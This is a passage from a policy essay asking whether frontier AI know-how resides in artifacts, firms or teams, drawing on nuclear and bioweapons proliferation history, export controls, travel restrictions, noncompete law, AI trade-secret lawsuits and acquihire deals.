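|---|---|---|---|
| Artifacts | Weights, code, logs | Secret designs | Security at labs, export licences for weights |
| Firms | Chips and data centres | Uranium and plutonium | Export controls on chips |
| Teams | Researchers | Grants for former Soviet scientists | Travel limits, rules on sharing know-how |

A government can act before the question is fully settled. If team and compute each raise the other's value, denying either does a lot of damage, so it makes sense to deny whichever is easier to count and slower to replace. For nuclear weapons, that has mostly meant uranium and plutonium, because producing them takes huge plants and inspectors can weigh them. Scholars have argued for three decades over whether know-how is also a barrier.

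### Could the bomb be uninvented?

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that the world could, in a qualified sense, uninvent nuclear weapons, though people often say this is impossible. Textbook physics would survive disarmament, but the designers' tacit knowledge would be lost if they died without training successors. After a gap of perhaps two generations, anyone who wanted a bomb would have to repeat something like the original invention.

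The article, reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), begins with the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, its future director, thought that about six people could solve the theoretical problems. The first plan for the laboratory had room for 43 people, including secretaries. Less than three years later the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000, largely because the physicists had underestimated the engineering.

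The two sociologists also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of American weapons laboratories. By then designers had computer programs of up to a million lines, but they insisted that the programs did not replace judgement, which they had acquired by working beside experienced colleagues and comparing predictions with tests. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in a CIA journal, Dennis estimates that it takes roughly ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a creative designer. He writes that even at the height of the Cold War, the United States had only about 50 such people. Mackenzie and Spinardi reported in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper article on their research, that the number was shrinking as designers retired.

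Many of the designers opposed a ban on nuclear tests, which gave them a motive to stress judgement. But the minority who favoured a ban also stressed it, as did computer specialists, who had more reason to praise the programs.

The third part of the evidence is the record of later national programmes, which could learn from the American one in varying degrees.

| Programme | Years from start to first test or weapon | Began by copying an earlier design |
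|---|---|---|
| United States | 3 | No |
| Soviet Union | 4 | Yes |
| Britain | 5 | Yes |
| France | 5 | No |
| China | about 9 | No |
| South Africa | 8 | Not known |
| India | about 10 | Not known |

The Soviet atomic bomb project is the closest historical match to a lab that steals a rival's files. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the American bomb in 1945, but no member of the Soviet team had worked on the original. Yuli Khariton, who led the design work, asked for 70 people and ended up needing many times that number. The copy took longer to build than the original.

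Britain had people as well as information. More than twenty members of its mission had worked at Los Alamos, and they later helped write a manual from memory, but they had not seen every part of the work. A 1944 plan called for a British atomic research establishment of fewer than 400 people, but by 1952 the programme had more than 5,000, over 1,000 of them working on weapons. So even with part of the Los Alamos team, Britain had to redo most of the work. American officials said that China later gave Pakistan a complete design, and Pakistan still needed several years to use it.

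These times are weaker evidence than they look. They include the time spent producing uranium or plutonium, which usually took far more people and money than the design. They also depend on how urgently a government wanted a bomb and how rich it was. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that nobody can work out from them how long the design alone takes. Every overseas programme also seems to have succeeded in its first test, which counts against the view that the skill is very local. Of the four countries that followed the United States from atomic to hydrogen bombs, three made that step faster than the United States did.

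The record of Livermore, America's second weapons laboratory, is suggestive but has a similar flaw. Its staff could read what Los Alamos had learned, and their first two tests, in 1953, both failed. But they had deliberately chosen a new design, so the failures are better evidence about trying something different without experience than about copying.

MacKenzie and Spinardi qualified their conclusion in other ways. Nobody can forget that the bomb works, which is a large part of what the first designers had to find out. Nuclear power stations also keep many of the relevant skills alive, and a crude weapon might need less skill than the ones their interviewees designed. Political scientists have since built on their argument. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats disarmament as dismantling a system of materials, institutions and skills, and the loss of tacit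 knowledge as one part of that process.

Dennis draws a more modest lesson that is more useful for policy. Missing know-how probably won't stop a determined programme, but it will make early work fail more often, cost more and take longer, which gives other governments time to act.

### Small teams and centrifuges

The gas centrifuge, a machine for enriching uranium, has a very different history. In the 1950s, the United States began trying to keep other countries from getting centrifuges. In 1954, American occupation authorities in West Germany stopped a German firm from selling some to Brazil, according to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents. Kemp (2014) argued in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* that such controls had stopped working decades earlier. He concluded that nearly every state could by then build a basic 1960s centrifuge without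 foreign help, and that formerly secret American and British government studies had reached similar views.

R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT who had advised the US State Department, told MIT News' *3 Questions* that he had studied 21 programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries. Jenkins, in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, counts 13 of 20 states as having built enrichment facilities without outside help. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) puts the number that managed with minimal resources at 14. The small differences don't affect the argument that most of the successful countries did the work themselves.

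The teams were tiny compared with Los Alamos. In the early 1960s the American government paid the Union Carbide Nuclear Company to find out how hard the job was. According to Kemp, as relayed by the National Security Archive, a team of no more than 15 people mastered the centrifuge and ran several as a connected system within 15 months. Australia's programme started with two engineers and had between three and six researchers in its first three years. The Australian team is a better model of a newcomer than the American one, because Union Carbide already ran large enrichment plants for the government.

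Kemp's explanation is that the technology stood still while ordinary engineering caught up with it. By the 1980s, a middling industrial country could build what had been state of the art in the 1950s. He would keep export controls, which still make it harder to build high-performance machines, but he thinks governments should put more effort into addressing the reasons states want weapons, such as fear of their neighbours or a wish for status. Most of the countries that could have built a bomb by this route chose not to.

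The two histories can be reconciled, because know-how often starts in a few people and ends up in products. MacKenzie and Spinardi looked mainly at whole weapons programmes of the 1940s to 1960s, when almost everything was new. Kemp looked at one stage of the work, done with a design that had stopped changing. Dennis describes this shift in a laboratory technique for copying DNA. At first each laboratory needed one technician with "golden hands", and later anyone could buy a machine that did the copying.

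Frontier AI keeps advancing, so its newest know-how is probably still early in that process. But a government that fears a particular danger doesn't care whether the model behind it is still at the frontier. If a model can break into a company's network, an equal one built by a follower next year will be about as dangerous, unless defences have improved. Kemp's history is therefore the better guide for any fixed level of ability, except that followers catch up in months instead of decades.

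The time is still useful. Open-weight models trail the frontier in cybersecurity by about six months, and defenders can use those months to find and fix flaws before anyone can download a model that exploits them. If controls on know-how lengthened the lag by half, defenders would get three more months. Whether that justifies the controls depends on how well defenders use the time.

### Organisations that couldn't use what they had

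Some programmes failed despite having money and equipment. Iraq bought much of what it needed from Western companies and had plenty of published information, but in roughly fifteen years it had not built a weapon. MacKenzie cites a judgement that its great weakness was a shortage of skilled staff, though it also lost a reactor to an Israeli air raid in 1981. Libya seems to have bought a promise of a complete system from A.Q. Khan, the Pakistani engineer who sold nuclear technology abroad, but never got the system to work. Kemp blames Libya's own political and bureaucratic institutions.

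In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley studied past biological weapons programmes, including the large American and Soviet ones and smaller covert efforts. She found that hiring scientists and getting materials did not predict success very well. Success depended on whether the organisation let people work together for long enough, share what they had learned and keep that knowledge when staff changed. Managers who demanded loyalty or unrealistic results got in the way, and so did secrecy, because dividing staff to avoid discovery also stops them from learning from one another.

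Her argument supports both the firm view and the team view, because people hold the know-how but a badly run organisation wastes it. It also suggests that nonproliferation has been easier than the spread of information would imply, since the governments most eager for a secret weapon are often bad at running research.

That is less comforting in AI. DeepSeek and Moonshot run research well, and because training language models is legal, they can openly sell to customers and publish papers.

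The same argument counts against security measures that divide up a lab's own researchers. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb project, wanted scientists to know only what their own jobs required. Oppenheimer persuaded him to let scientists discuss the whole project with one another inside Los Alamos. That probably sped up the work, but it also let Fuchs learn a great deal that he passed to the Soviet Union. AI labs face the same choice. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had tightened its security after DeepSeek's success, and that during the development of o1 staff could discuss the model in shared offices only with colleagues who had clearance for it. If team-specific capital depends on knowing who knows what, such rules will weaken some of the capability they are meant to protect.

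### Paying scientists to stay

The largest attempt to control proliferation through people began when the Soviet Union collapsed. PONARS Eurasia's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?* describes plummeting salaries, little money for research and few new recruits, just as weapons scientists became free to go abroad. The United States and its partners responded with jobs and grants. The Congressional Research Service (2005) explains that science centres in Moscow and Kiev funded research by scientists and engineers so that they would not sell what they knew. The centres were part of a wider American programme, described by the Arms Control Association, that also dismantled weapons and secured materials.

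In *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (2005), Ball and Gerber surveyed 602 Russian physicists, chemists and biologists to test whether the Western grants worked. About a fifth said they would consider working in a country such as North Korea, Iran or Syria, and grant recipients were markedly less likely to say so.

This survey is the best available evidence that a government can influence where dangerous know-how goes by treating the relevant experts well. But considering a move is much easier than making one, and some respondents may have hidden their real intentions. The scientists who won Western grants may also have had better prospects at home or warmer feelings towards the West before they received them.

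Hard evidence about departures is scarce. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* cites a Pentagon adviser's estimate that about 300 former scientists of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons organisation, had emigrated. Nobody knew how many had gone to countries of concern. One former director wrote in his memoirs that he had offered his services to the Chinese embassy in Moscow in 1992, when he was desperate for work. The Diplomat's *Spotting Nuclear Weapons Scientists* (2011) discussed a man who had worked for three decades at a leading Soviet weapons institute and was suspected of helping Iran. He denied it and said his work had not concerned nuclear weapons.

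Know-how could also leave without anyone emigrating. Parrish and Robinson (2000) warned that institutes in the former Soviet Union were training foreign specialists in weapons technology. Russia closed one such course for Iranian students in St Petersburg in 1998. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* asks where would-be nuclear states found their workforce if they weren't recruiting unemployed Soviet designers. Ordinary universities are a plausible answer, and grants to former Soviet designers would not stop people from training there.

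AI researchers are hardly in the position of Russian physicists in 1992. The leading American labs pay far more than DeepSeek does, so the market already gives researchers a reason to stay, as the science centres did for the physicists. The danger would come if the labs ran out of money, because teams from bankrupt firms often reunite at a new employer, which could be abroad. A government that accepts the team view should plan for that, perhaps by having jobs ready at national laboratories or other domestic firms, which would cost little compared with a data centre.

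### Controls on chips, weights and ideas

American policy on AI has leaned towards the view that firms carry frontier capability. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China, reasoning that chips are scarce and hard to make. But in December 2025 President Trump announced that he would let Nvidia sell China its H200, a more powerful chip than the restrictions had previously allowed.

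A less noticed part of the same 2022 rules barred American citizens and permanent residents from helping to develop or produce advanced chips in China without a licence. The Financial Times reported within days that Yangtze Memory, a large Chinese chipmaker, had asked its American staff to leave. A rule like this can work quickly, because a passport is easy to check and the penalty falls on the individual. But it applies only to a country's own citizens and residents, and most of DeepSeek's early authors had never worked outside China.

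Weights were under export control for a much shorter time. In January 2025, a week before it left office, the Biden administration published a rule that would have required export licences for the weights of the most powerful closed models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. It exempted open-weight models. On 13 May, two days before companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced that it would withdraw the rule, saying it would have stifled innovation. In its AI Action Plan that July, the Trump administration asked agencies to help labs protect themselves against hackers and disloyal staff, and encouraged companies to release open-weight models.

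Licences would not have stopped thieves anyway. Preventing theft depends on security inside the labs, and a 2024 report from RAND, an American policy institute, lists 38 distinct ways to steal weights. Since a thief could run a stolen model without being able to build its successor, weight security does more to prevent misuse than to protect a lead.

The main American rule on know-how, the "deemed export" rule, is older than modern AI. A company that shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign citizen inside the United States must treat this as an export to that person's country, and may need a licence. The rule exempts permanent residents and refugees, as well as published information and basic research intended for publication.

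The deemed export rule reaches little of what a training team knows, because the list of controlled technologies covers chips and chipmaking equipment far more than methods for training a model. Even for advanced chips, the Commerce Department left deemed exports out when it tightened its controls in October 2023, and asked the public whether to include them. A researcher from almost any country can therefore join an American lab and learn how it trains its models, subject mainly to visa limits and the lab's own secrecy.

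*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes that states track advanced AI chips much as they track uranium and plutonium, and that labs guard research ideas as well as weights. It was written by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI. Three months after it was published, Wang was at Meta, which was hiring its competitors' researchers. That hiring didn't take researchers to a hostile country, but it shows how freely algorithmic ideas move without anyone stealing a file.

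Ideas are harder to control than chips or weights. Inspectors can count chips, and a lab can keep its weights on a few guarded machines, but researchers take ideas with them when they change jobs, and others may think of the same ideas independently. Since the leading labs already publish little about how they train models, government secrecy would mostly add protection against espionage and careless talk.

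Official secrecy can also draw attention to what it is meant to hide. In 1979 the American government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb. The effort eventually failed, and the case publicized the article and partly confirmed its contents. In AI, secrecy would also shut out the academics and independent testers who look for faults in models.

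### Limits on travel and their cost

China has gone further in controlling people. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that officials had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States and, if they did go, to report their plans beforehand and brief the authorities afterwards. The Information reported that DeepSeek had barred some of its staff from travelling abroad freely and that its parent company was holding some passports. In March 2026, according to the Financial Times, China barred two founders of Manus, a startup that had moved to Singapore, from leaving the country while officials reviewed its sale to Meta.

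Those reports suggest that Beijing takes the team view seriously, at least for a few people. It is hard to tell whether the travel restrictions keep know-how in China. DeepSeek has kept a stable core of authors, but it already had one before anyone reported the restrictions.

Limits on researchers' travel also keep a country from gaining know-how. The British groups that built TEA lasers learned how through visits and staff exchanges. If the same holds in AI, a country that is behind loses more than it protects by keeping its researchers at home, because they have more to learn abroad than to give away. A country in the lead benefits more from travel limits, though it may not stay in the lead.

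Preventing researchers from leaving a country seriously harms them. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which the United States has ratified and China has signed but not ratified, includes the right to leave any country, including one's own. Researchers whose employers hold their passports also have little power to object to the work, so a government that confines its experts may hear less from them when something is going wrong.

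The United States has no general ban on AI researchers leaving, but suspicion can push them out. The Justice Department's China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that ran from 2018 to 2022, prosecuted a number of academics over undisclosed ties to China, and several of the cases collapsed. In a later survey of about 1,300 American researchers of Chinese descent, by the sociologist Yu Xie and colleagues, 61 percent said they had thought about leaving the country. Like the survey of Russian scientists, this one recorded thoughts of leaving rather than departures, and worried people may have been more willing to answer.

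The best-known departure was involuntary. Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology, lost his security clearance in 1950 after officials accused him of communist sympathies. The government kept him under restriction for five years, then let him go to China in 1955 in exchange for American prisoners. He then led China's missile programme. Much of his American know-how must have been out of date when he left, but he could train others and organise a programme, skills that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's account would count as more valuable.

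A similar mistake in AI would affect many more people. MacroPolo, a think tank that studied China's economy, looked at researchers with papers at a leading AI conference in 2022. It found that 38 percent of the top researchers at American institutions had earned their undergraduate degrees in China, slightly more than had earned them in the United States. Most seem content to stay. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment and a colleague followed 100 such researchers from 2019 and found 87 still working at American institutions in 2025.

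Permanent residence weakens one approach to people while strengthening the other. When a foreign researcher becomes a permanent resident of the United States, the deemed export rule no longer applies, so the government loses its legal control over what that person may learn at work. But the researcher also gains secure access to the job market and a reason to build a life there. If Ball and Gerber were right about Russian scientists, that reason to stay probably protects more know-how than the licence did.

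## What the answer means for noncompetes, trade secrets and merger review

Most researchers who change labs stay in the same country, so employment and competition law affect them far more than export rules do. Employment law can delay a researcher's move to a competitor by a year, and competition law can treat a company that hires a whole team as if it had bought a business.

### Whom each rule binds

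| Legal tool | Whom it binds | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Noncompete | The employee who signed it | Working for a competitor for a set time |
| Paid notice, or garden leave | The employee, who stays on the payroll at home | Starting a new job before the notice ends |
| Ban on soliciting colleagues | The former employee | Inviting old teammates to follow |
| Trade secret law | Anyone, including the new employer | Taking, revealing or using secret information |
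| Springboard injunction (England) | The team and its new employer | Profiting from a head start gained unlawfully |
| Merger review | The company making the acquisition | Buying a competitor |

A noncompete keeps a person from working for competitors, so it covers everything that person knows. A firm needs one to protect general know-how (*g* in the earlier sum), which a competitor could use at once, but not firm-specific know-how (*f*), which loses its value when someone leaves. As a side effect, a noncompete often harms the know-how that colleagues share (*t*).

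Trade secret law works best if capability lives in artifacts. A company that sues must identify specific information that it kept secret and that was valuable because it was secret. That is easy for a stolen codebase but hard for a researcher's sense of which training runs will go wrong, and employees may generally take their skill and experience to the next job. Most American states have adopted the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, whose official comments extend protection to research showing that a process doesn't work, so a lab's record of failed runs could qualify. But a researcher who avoids ideas that failed at a previous lab leaves little evidence of having used that knowledge.

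Some rules deal with teams directly. Even in California, an executive who secretly recruits colleagues for a competitor while still on the payroll can be liable for breaching a duty of loyalty, as the state's Supreme Court held in 1966. English judges can go further and issue a springboard injunction, which stops a team and its new employer from using an advantage they gained by breaking the law or their contracts. The injunction lasts roughly as long as the unfair head start would have. In 2010 the High Court in London found that the brokerage BGC had conspired to lure groups of brokers from its rival Tullett Prebon by inducing them to break their contracts. The judge also temporarily barred BGC from recruiting more.

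An English court that does this is protecting something close to team-specific capital, since the harm comes from losing many people at once. But the court will make the order only if there has been wrongdoing. If ten colleagues each work out their notice, take no files and recruit nobody while employed, they can usually start together at a competitor once their other restrictions end.

### Five colleagues and five dates

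Those other restrictions may end on different days. Suppose five colleagues resign together, hoping to found a company. They signed their contracts in different years, and their noncompetes last 0, 3, 6, 9 and 12 months. The company can't have all five until a year has passed. By then the other four will have been free to join for 12, 9, 6 and 3 months, a combined wait of 30 months.

If the noncompetes of a five-person team expire one at a time, three months apart, the last member becomes free to work a year after the first. If each member who is free has a 10 percent chance each month of taking another job for good, the chance that all five are still available at the end of that year is 0.9³⁰, or about 4 percent. On average, about three will be left, and only about a third of the ten working pairs will be intact. The team has therefore probably broken up by the time all five are free to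 work.

If all five had six-month noncompetes instead, the total time out of the market would still be 30 months, but they could all start work on the same day. The damage to the team comes from the staggered end dates, which can't be seen in any single contract.

A rich employer can get around staggered restrictions by hiring each person as they become free, or by paying them while they wait. Founders without money can't, so the restrictions harm new companies more than large ones. A ban on soliciting colleagues adds to the harm, because the first people free to move aren't allowed to invite the others. Anyone who takes a job in the meantime may also sign a new noncompete. These effects may partly explain why teams from bankrupt firms reunited less often in states that enforce noncompetes.

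### What happened where the law differed

In 1975 Silicon Valley and the Route 128 area around Boston had about the same number of technology jobs. Over the next 15 years Silicon Valley added some 150,000, three times as many as Route 128. AnnaLee Saxenian, who made that comparison, credited California's more open business culture. In *The Legal Infrastructure of High Technology Industrial Districts* (1999), the law professor Ronald Gilson proposed that the cause was a difference in law. California had refused to enforce noncompetes since 1872, while Massachusetts enforced them. Engineers in California could take know-how from one company to the next, so each company lost some to other companies but also gained some from them.

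Gilson argued that no company would choose this arrangement for itself, because each would rather restrict its own staff and hire freely from the rest. In his account, the law solved the problem by taking the choice away. But his argument rests on a comparison of two regions that differed in many other ways. The computer makers around Boston, for example, had committed to minicomputers just before personal computers replaced them. Later work by Bruce Fallick, Charles Fleischman and James Rebitzer partly supported Gilson. It found that computer workers changed jobs more often in Silicon Valley and elsewhere in California than in other states, but Californians in other industries did not.

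Michigan provides a cleaner test because its law changed by accident. The state had banned noncompetes since 1905, but in 1985 its legislature repealed the ban as part of an antitrust reform, apparently without noticing. *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (Marx, Strumsky and Fleming, 2009) used patents to track inventors and compared Michigan with states that still did not enforce noncompetes. After the change, Michigan inventors' mobility fell by 8.1 percent relative to the others. The fall was about twice as large for inventors who had firm-specific skills or worked in a narrow field.

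AI researchers who train frontier models are specialists of this kind, so the average probably understates the effect on them. However, the method misses job changes by inventors who do not patent again in their new jobs. Marx, Fleming and Jasjit Singh later found that enforcement also pushed inventors out of Michigan to states that did not enforce noncompetes, and that more productive inventors were more likely to leave. A government that enforces noncompetes more strictly to keep know-how at home could therefore lose some of the people it most wants.

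Noncompetes affect new companies as well as job moves between existing ones. Evan Starr, Natarajan Balasubramanian and Mariko Sakakibara used records of new firms in 30 American states in *Screening Spinouts?* (2018). States that enforced noncompetes more strictly had fewer spinouts in the same industry as the founders' old employer, but the spinouts that did form started larger and were more likely to survive. The likely reason is that people willing to risk a lawsuit or sit out a year tend to have a better idea or richer backers than those who give up.

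If that carries over to AI, strict enforcement might not prevent another company like Anthropic, whose founders had experience and investors. It would probably prevent some smaller labs, and nobody can tell in advance which of those would have mattered. A year's wait would also do more harm in AI than in most industries, because know-how becomes outdated so quickly.

Matthew Johnson, Michael Lipsitz and Alison Pei, in *Innovation and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements* (2023), studied every change in state noncompete law from 1991 to 2014. When a state made noncompetes easier to enforce by an average amount, its citation-weighted patenting fell 16 to 19 percent over the next ten years. The loss spread across state borders, so the total effect was several times the local one.

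This is the strongest evidence against noncompetes because it covers many legal changes in both directions and measures new inventions instead of job moves. I would still be cautious about applying the size of the effect to frontier labs, which protect their best ideas mainly through secrecy.

A firm whose staff can't leave also has less reason to patent, because secrecy works better, so some of the fall in patents may not reflect less invention. Johnson and colleagues tested for this and concluded that most of the fall was a real loss of invention.

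### The case for holding people to their contracts

The argument for noncompetes is that they protect a lab's investment in learning. Suppose a lab is considering an experiment that costs $100 million. The lessons are worth $150 million to the lab if they stay inside and $60 million if a researcher takes them to a competitor. If the chance of that is 40 percent, the lessons are worth $114 million on average, and the lab runs the experiment. If the chance is 70 percent, they are worth $87 million, and the lab drops it. A noncompete that reduces the risk of a leak can therefore lead to research that nobody would otherwise do.

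Evidence supports the first step of this argument. Jessica Jeffers found that when states strengthened noncompete enforcement, established companies in knowledge-intensive industries lost fewer staff and invested more, but fewer new companies appeared. Johnson and colleagues found that listed companies also spent more on research and development, but this did not increase innovation overall, apparently because know-how spread more slowly. In the invented example, the lab ignores the value of the lessons to its competitors, which may exceed its own loss.

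OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta spend more on research than almost any companies in history, even though they are all headquartered in California, where noncompetes are void. They might spend even more if their researchers couldn't leave, but the industry has no obvious shortage of investment.

Defenders of noncompetes can answer that companies without them protect themselves in other ways, some of them worse. A lab can delay share awards, which discourages people from leaving much as a contract would. It can also tell each researcher less, which harms its teams in the same way as strict security rules.

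### The law in 2026

In April 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) voted three to two to ban nearly all noncompetes. It estimated that they covered about 30 million people and that a ban would add 17,000 to 29,000 patents a year. In August, two weeks before the rule was due to take effect, a federal judge in Texas set it aside nationwide, ruling that the agency had no power to make it. The FTC appealed, then dropped the appeal in September 2025 under a new chair, Andrew Ferguson, who had voted against the rule. It now challenges noncompetes case by case.

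State law therefore still decides whether a noncompete is enforceable, and the states disagree. California has banned noncompetes since 1872, and since January 2024 its statutes have declared them void wherever the employee signed them, although courts elsewhere may not agree. Minnesota, North Dakota and Oklahoma also refuse to enforce most noncompetes. Florida moved the other way in 2025 with a law that lets employers hold highly paid staff to noncompetes of up to four years, during which a frontier model would pass through several generations.

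English courts enforce a noncompete if it goes no further than reasonably necessary to protect a legitimate interest. In 2023 the Conservative government said it would cap noncompetes at three months, but it left office without passing a law. The Labour government published a paper in November 2025 with options ranging from a cap to a complete ban, and took comments until February 2026.

The best-known noncompetes in AI are those of Google DeepMind's London staff. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that some staff had noncompetes of six months, and some senior researchers a year, often on full pay. Google replied that it used noncompetes selectively and that its terms were in line with the market. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind research director who had moved to Microsoft, publicly urged people not to sign them.

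A researcher who spends a year-long noncompete on full pay, away from frontier models, loses a year of learning and will return with know-how that competitors have mostly matched, which is what Google would be paying for. Colleagues who resigned a few months earlier or later will also be free on different dates. Google cannot enforce noncompetes on its staff in California, where Noam Shazeer and Jeff Dean worked, so it is an unusually good subject for a comparison. If noncompetes keep teams together, DeepMind's London groups should break up less often than Google's Californian ones.

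### xAI's suits

Where employers can't use noncompetes, they sue over trade secrets instead. In the summer of 2025, eight engineers and executives left xAI, nearly all of them for OpenAI. That August xAI sued one of them, Xuechen Li, an early engineer. According to Bloomberg Government's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025), xAI alleged that Li had sold about $7 million of shares, resigned three days later and admitted in writing to stealing trade secrets. Li has since denied wrongdoing.

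A judge ordered Li not to take any role at OpenAI until xAI had confirmed that its files were gone, and OpenAI withdrew its job offer. In September xAI sued OpenAI as well, accusing it of organising the departures to obtain secrets.

Judge Rita Lin dismissed that second suit in February 2026. Courthouse News Service's *OpenAI fends off xAi's claims of trade secret theft* (2026) reports that xAI alleged Li had uploaded its entire source code to a personal account and another engineer had copied files to a personal device. Two of the eight had talked to the same OpenAI recruiter on an encrypted messaging app. Lin accepted that xAI might have a case against a couple of its former employees. But she found no facts suggesting that OpenAI had encouraged the thefts or used what the employees took, and wrote that "mere possession of trade secrets is not sufficient".

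xAI tried again, this time concentrating on a presentation that Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. On 15 June Lin dismissed the case for good. Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026) reports her reasoning that interviewers routinely ask candidates about past work, and that a ruling for xAI could make employers liable whenever they did so.

The outcome depended partly on California's rejection of "inevitable disclosure". Courts in some other states accept this doctrine, which lets an employer argue that a former employee's new job is so similar to the old one that they can't help using its trade secrets. In 1995, a federal appeals court upheld an order that kept a former PepsiCo manager out of a job at Quaker for several months. *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, an analysis by the American law firm Beck Reed Riden,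 explains that a California court refused to adopt the doctrine in 2002 because it would in effect impose a noncompete.

A company that quickly wins a court order against a departing employee can weaken its own case against the new employer. Because the order against Li kept him out of OpenAI, xAI could not plausibly argue that OpenAI had used his knowledge.

Even a stronger complaint would have been hard to prove. In an older industry, if a competitor suddenly ships a product it had no means to design, that is strong evidence of theft. In a 2019 case over self-driving cars, WeRide persuaded a judge that a competitor must have used its code, partly because the competitor demonstrated advanced driving ten weeks after a former WeRide employee's last day. Speed is much weaker evidence in AI, where labs often catch up with one another within months. And nobody can find a stolen idea by inspecting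 a finished model. A lawyer would need the other lab's training records, which a court won't order the lab to hand over until the complaint has survived a motion to dismiss.

### Apple against OpenAI

Apple has got further with a similar complaint, though its case concerns devices rather than models. In July 2026 it sued OpenAI, OpenAI's hardware subsidiary io Products and two former Apple employees. Tang Tan, OpenAI's chief hardware officer, spent 24 years at Apple, and Chang Liu was an engineer there for eight. According to Axios, more than 400 former Apple employees now work at OpenAI, and Apple says OpenAI's interviewers used Apple's internal codenames to draw secrets out of candidates.

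In August Apple said that at least 11 more former employees had kept or used its information, and called this "misappropriation at the organizational level" (quoted in Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets*). But Apple has accused only about 3 percent of the employees who moved to OpenAI.

OpenAI denies the allegations and says Apple is trying to stop people from leaving. On 14 October Judge Edward Davila said he was "highly likely" to grant an injunction against the use of Apple's information, but he called Apple's request to inspect every relevant device a "huge ask". Claims Journal's *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker* (2026) reports that hours earlier OpenAI had accused a former employee who had gone back to Apple of sending more than a hundred confidential files to personal accounts. Apple said it had found no evidence of this.

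The next day, OpenAI and the other defendants agreed not to use or disclose Apple's confidential information, to preserve evidence, and to give Apple's expert copies of devices and accounts that held the information. Davila approved the agreement on 16 October, which made the injunction request moot. The Dispute Index's *Apple sues OpenAI over trade secrets taken by former employees* (2026) notes that no court has ruled on whether anyone took a trade secret.

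The agreement protects files and identifiable information but leaves 400 people free to keep working at OpenAI. If much of Apple's hardware skill went with them as experience and habits of working together, Apple can't recover it through the lawsuit.

### Hiring the team without buying the company

A company that wants a whole team can also pay the team's employer, as Microsoft did with Inflection. Several similar deals followed, known as hire-and-license deals or reverse acquihires.

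| Startup | Hiring company | Reported payment | Staff who moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adept, June 2024 | Amazon | about $330 million | about two thirds |
| Character.AI, August 2024 | Google | about $2.7 billion | about 30 of 130 |
| Windsurf, July 2025 | Google | $2.4 billion | about 40 of 250 |
| Groq, December 2025 | Nvidia | $17 billion to $20 billion | about 90% |
| Poolside, by September 2026 | Nvidia | $6 billion | 109 people |

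Most of these figures come from press reports, and the staff counts are approximate. Windsurf made an AI coding assistant, Groq designs chips for running models, and Poolside builds coding models. Google hired about a sixth of Windsurf's staff, mainly its founders and researchers, while Nvidia hired nearly everyone at Groq. Another startup, Cognition, bought the rest of Windsurf days after the Google deal.

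The payments come to about $55 million per person hired from Poolside, $60 million from Windsurf and $90 million from Character.AI. Google paid about $15 million per person for DNNresearch in 2012. These sums went largely to the startups and their investors and also paid for licences, so they don't show what it costs to hire a researcher.

The Windsurf and Character.AI deals are still informative. Both companies were in California, where Google could have offered jobs to the same people and paid their employers nothing. It paid billions instead, presumably to have the whole group arrive at once, with the right to keep using their old work and no lawsuits from investors. The payments therefore reflect both the value of a team and the value of avoiding legal disputes. A buyer who thought only individual stars mattered would have had less reason to pay for either.

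What happens to the startup afterwards tests the firm view. Meta's purchase of 49 percent of Scale AI, which brought it Alexandr Wang, was not a licensing deal but had a similar effect. Three Democratic senators wrote in a February 2026 letter that Scale then cut 200 employees and 500 contractors and lost Google, its largest customer (Senator Warren's office, 2026). Google left because it now saw Scale as part of Meta, so both Meta's stake and Wang's departure hurt Scale.

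### Are people assets?

American law requires companies to notify regulators before large acquisitions of "assets or stock". Lawyers for the hiring companies have a straightforward argument that these deals involve neither. Employees are not property, and the people hired can resign the next morning, as some of Meta's recruits nearly did. A non-exclusive licence leaves the startup free to use its technology and license it to others, so the startup gives up nothing a regulator would normally count as an asset.

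The opposing argument, which British regulators accepted in the Inflection case, is that a working team is worth more than its members hired separately. The European Commission took a similar view of that deal, though it had no power to review one so small. American regulators might be able to use an anti-avoidance rule that the senators quoted, which tells them to disregard any device meant to avoid the duty to notify and to look at the substance of the deal. But the rule helps only if that substance is an acquisition of assets, which again depends on whether a team counts as an asset.

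Ferguson has not committed to a position. In January 2026 he told an interviewer that the FTC was "beginning to look very closely at how these things work" and might issue guidance. Mintz's *AI Acquihires Under Fire*, a law firm's commentary, reports that Ferguson saw no single rule for when such a deal becomes an acquisition and doubted that formal rulemaking was the best answer. The three senators wanted regulators to block or reverse deals that broke the law.

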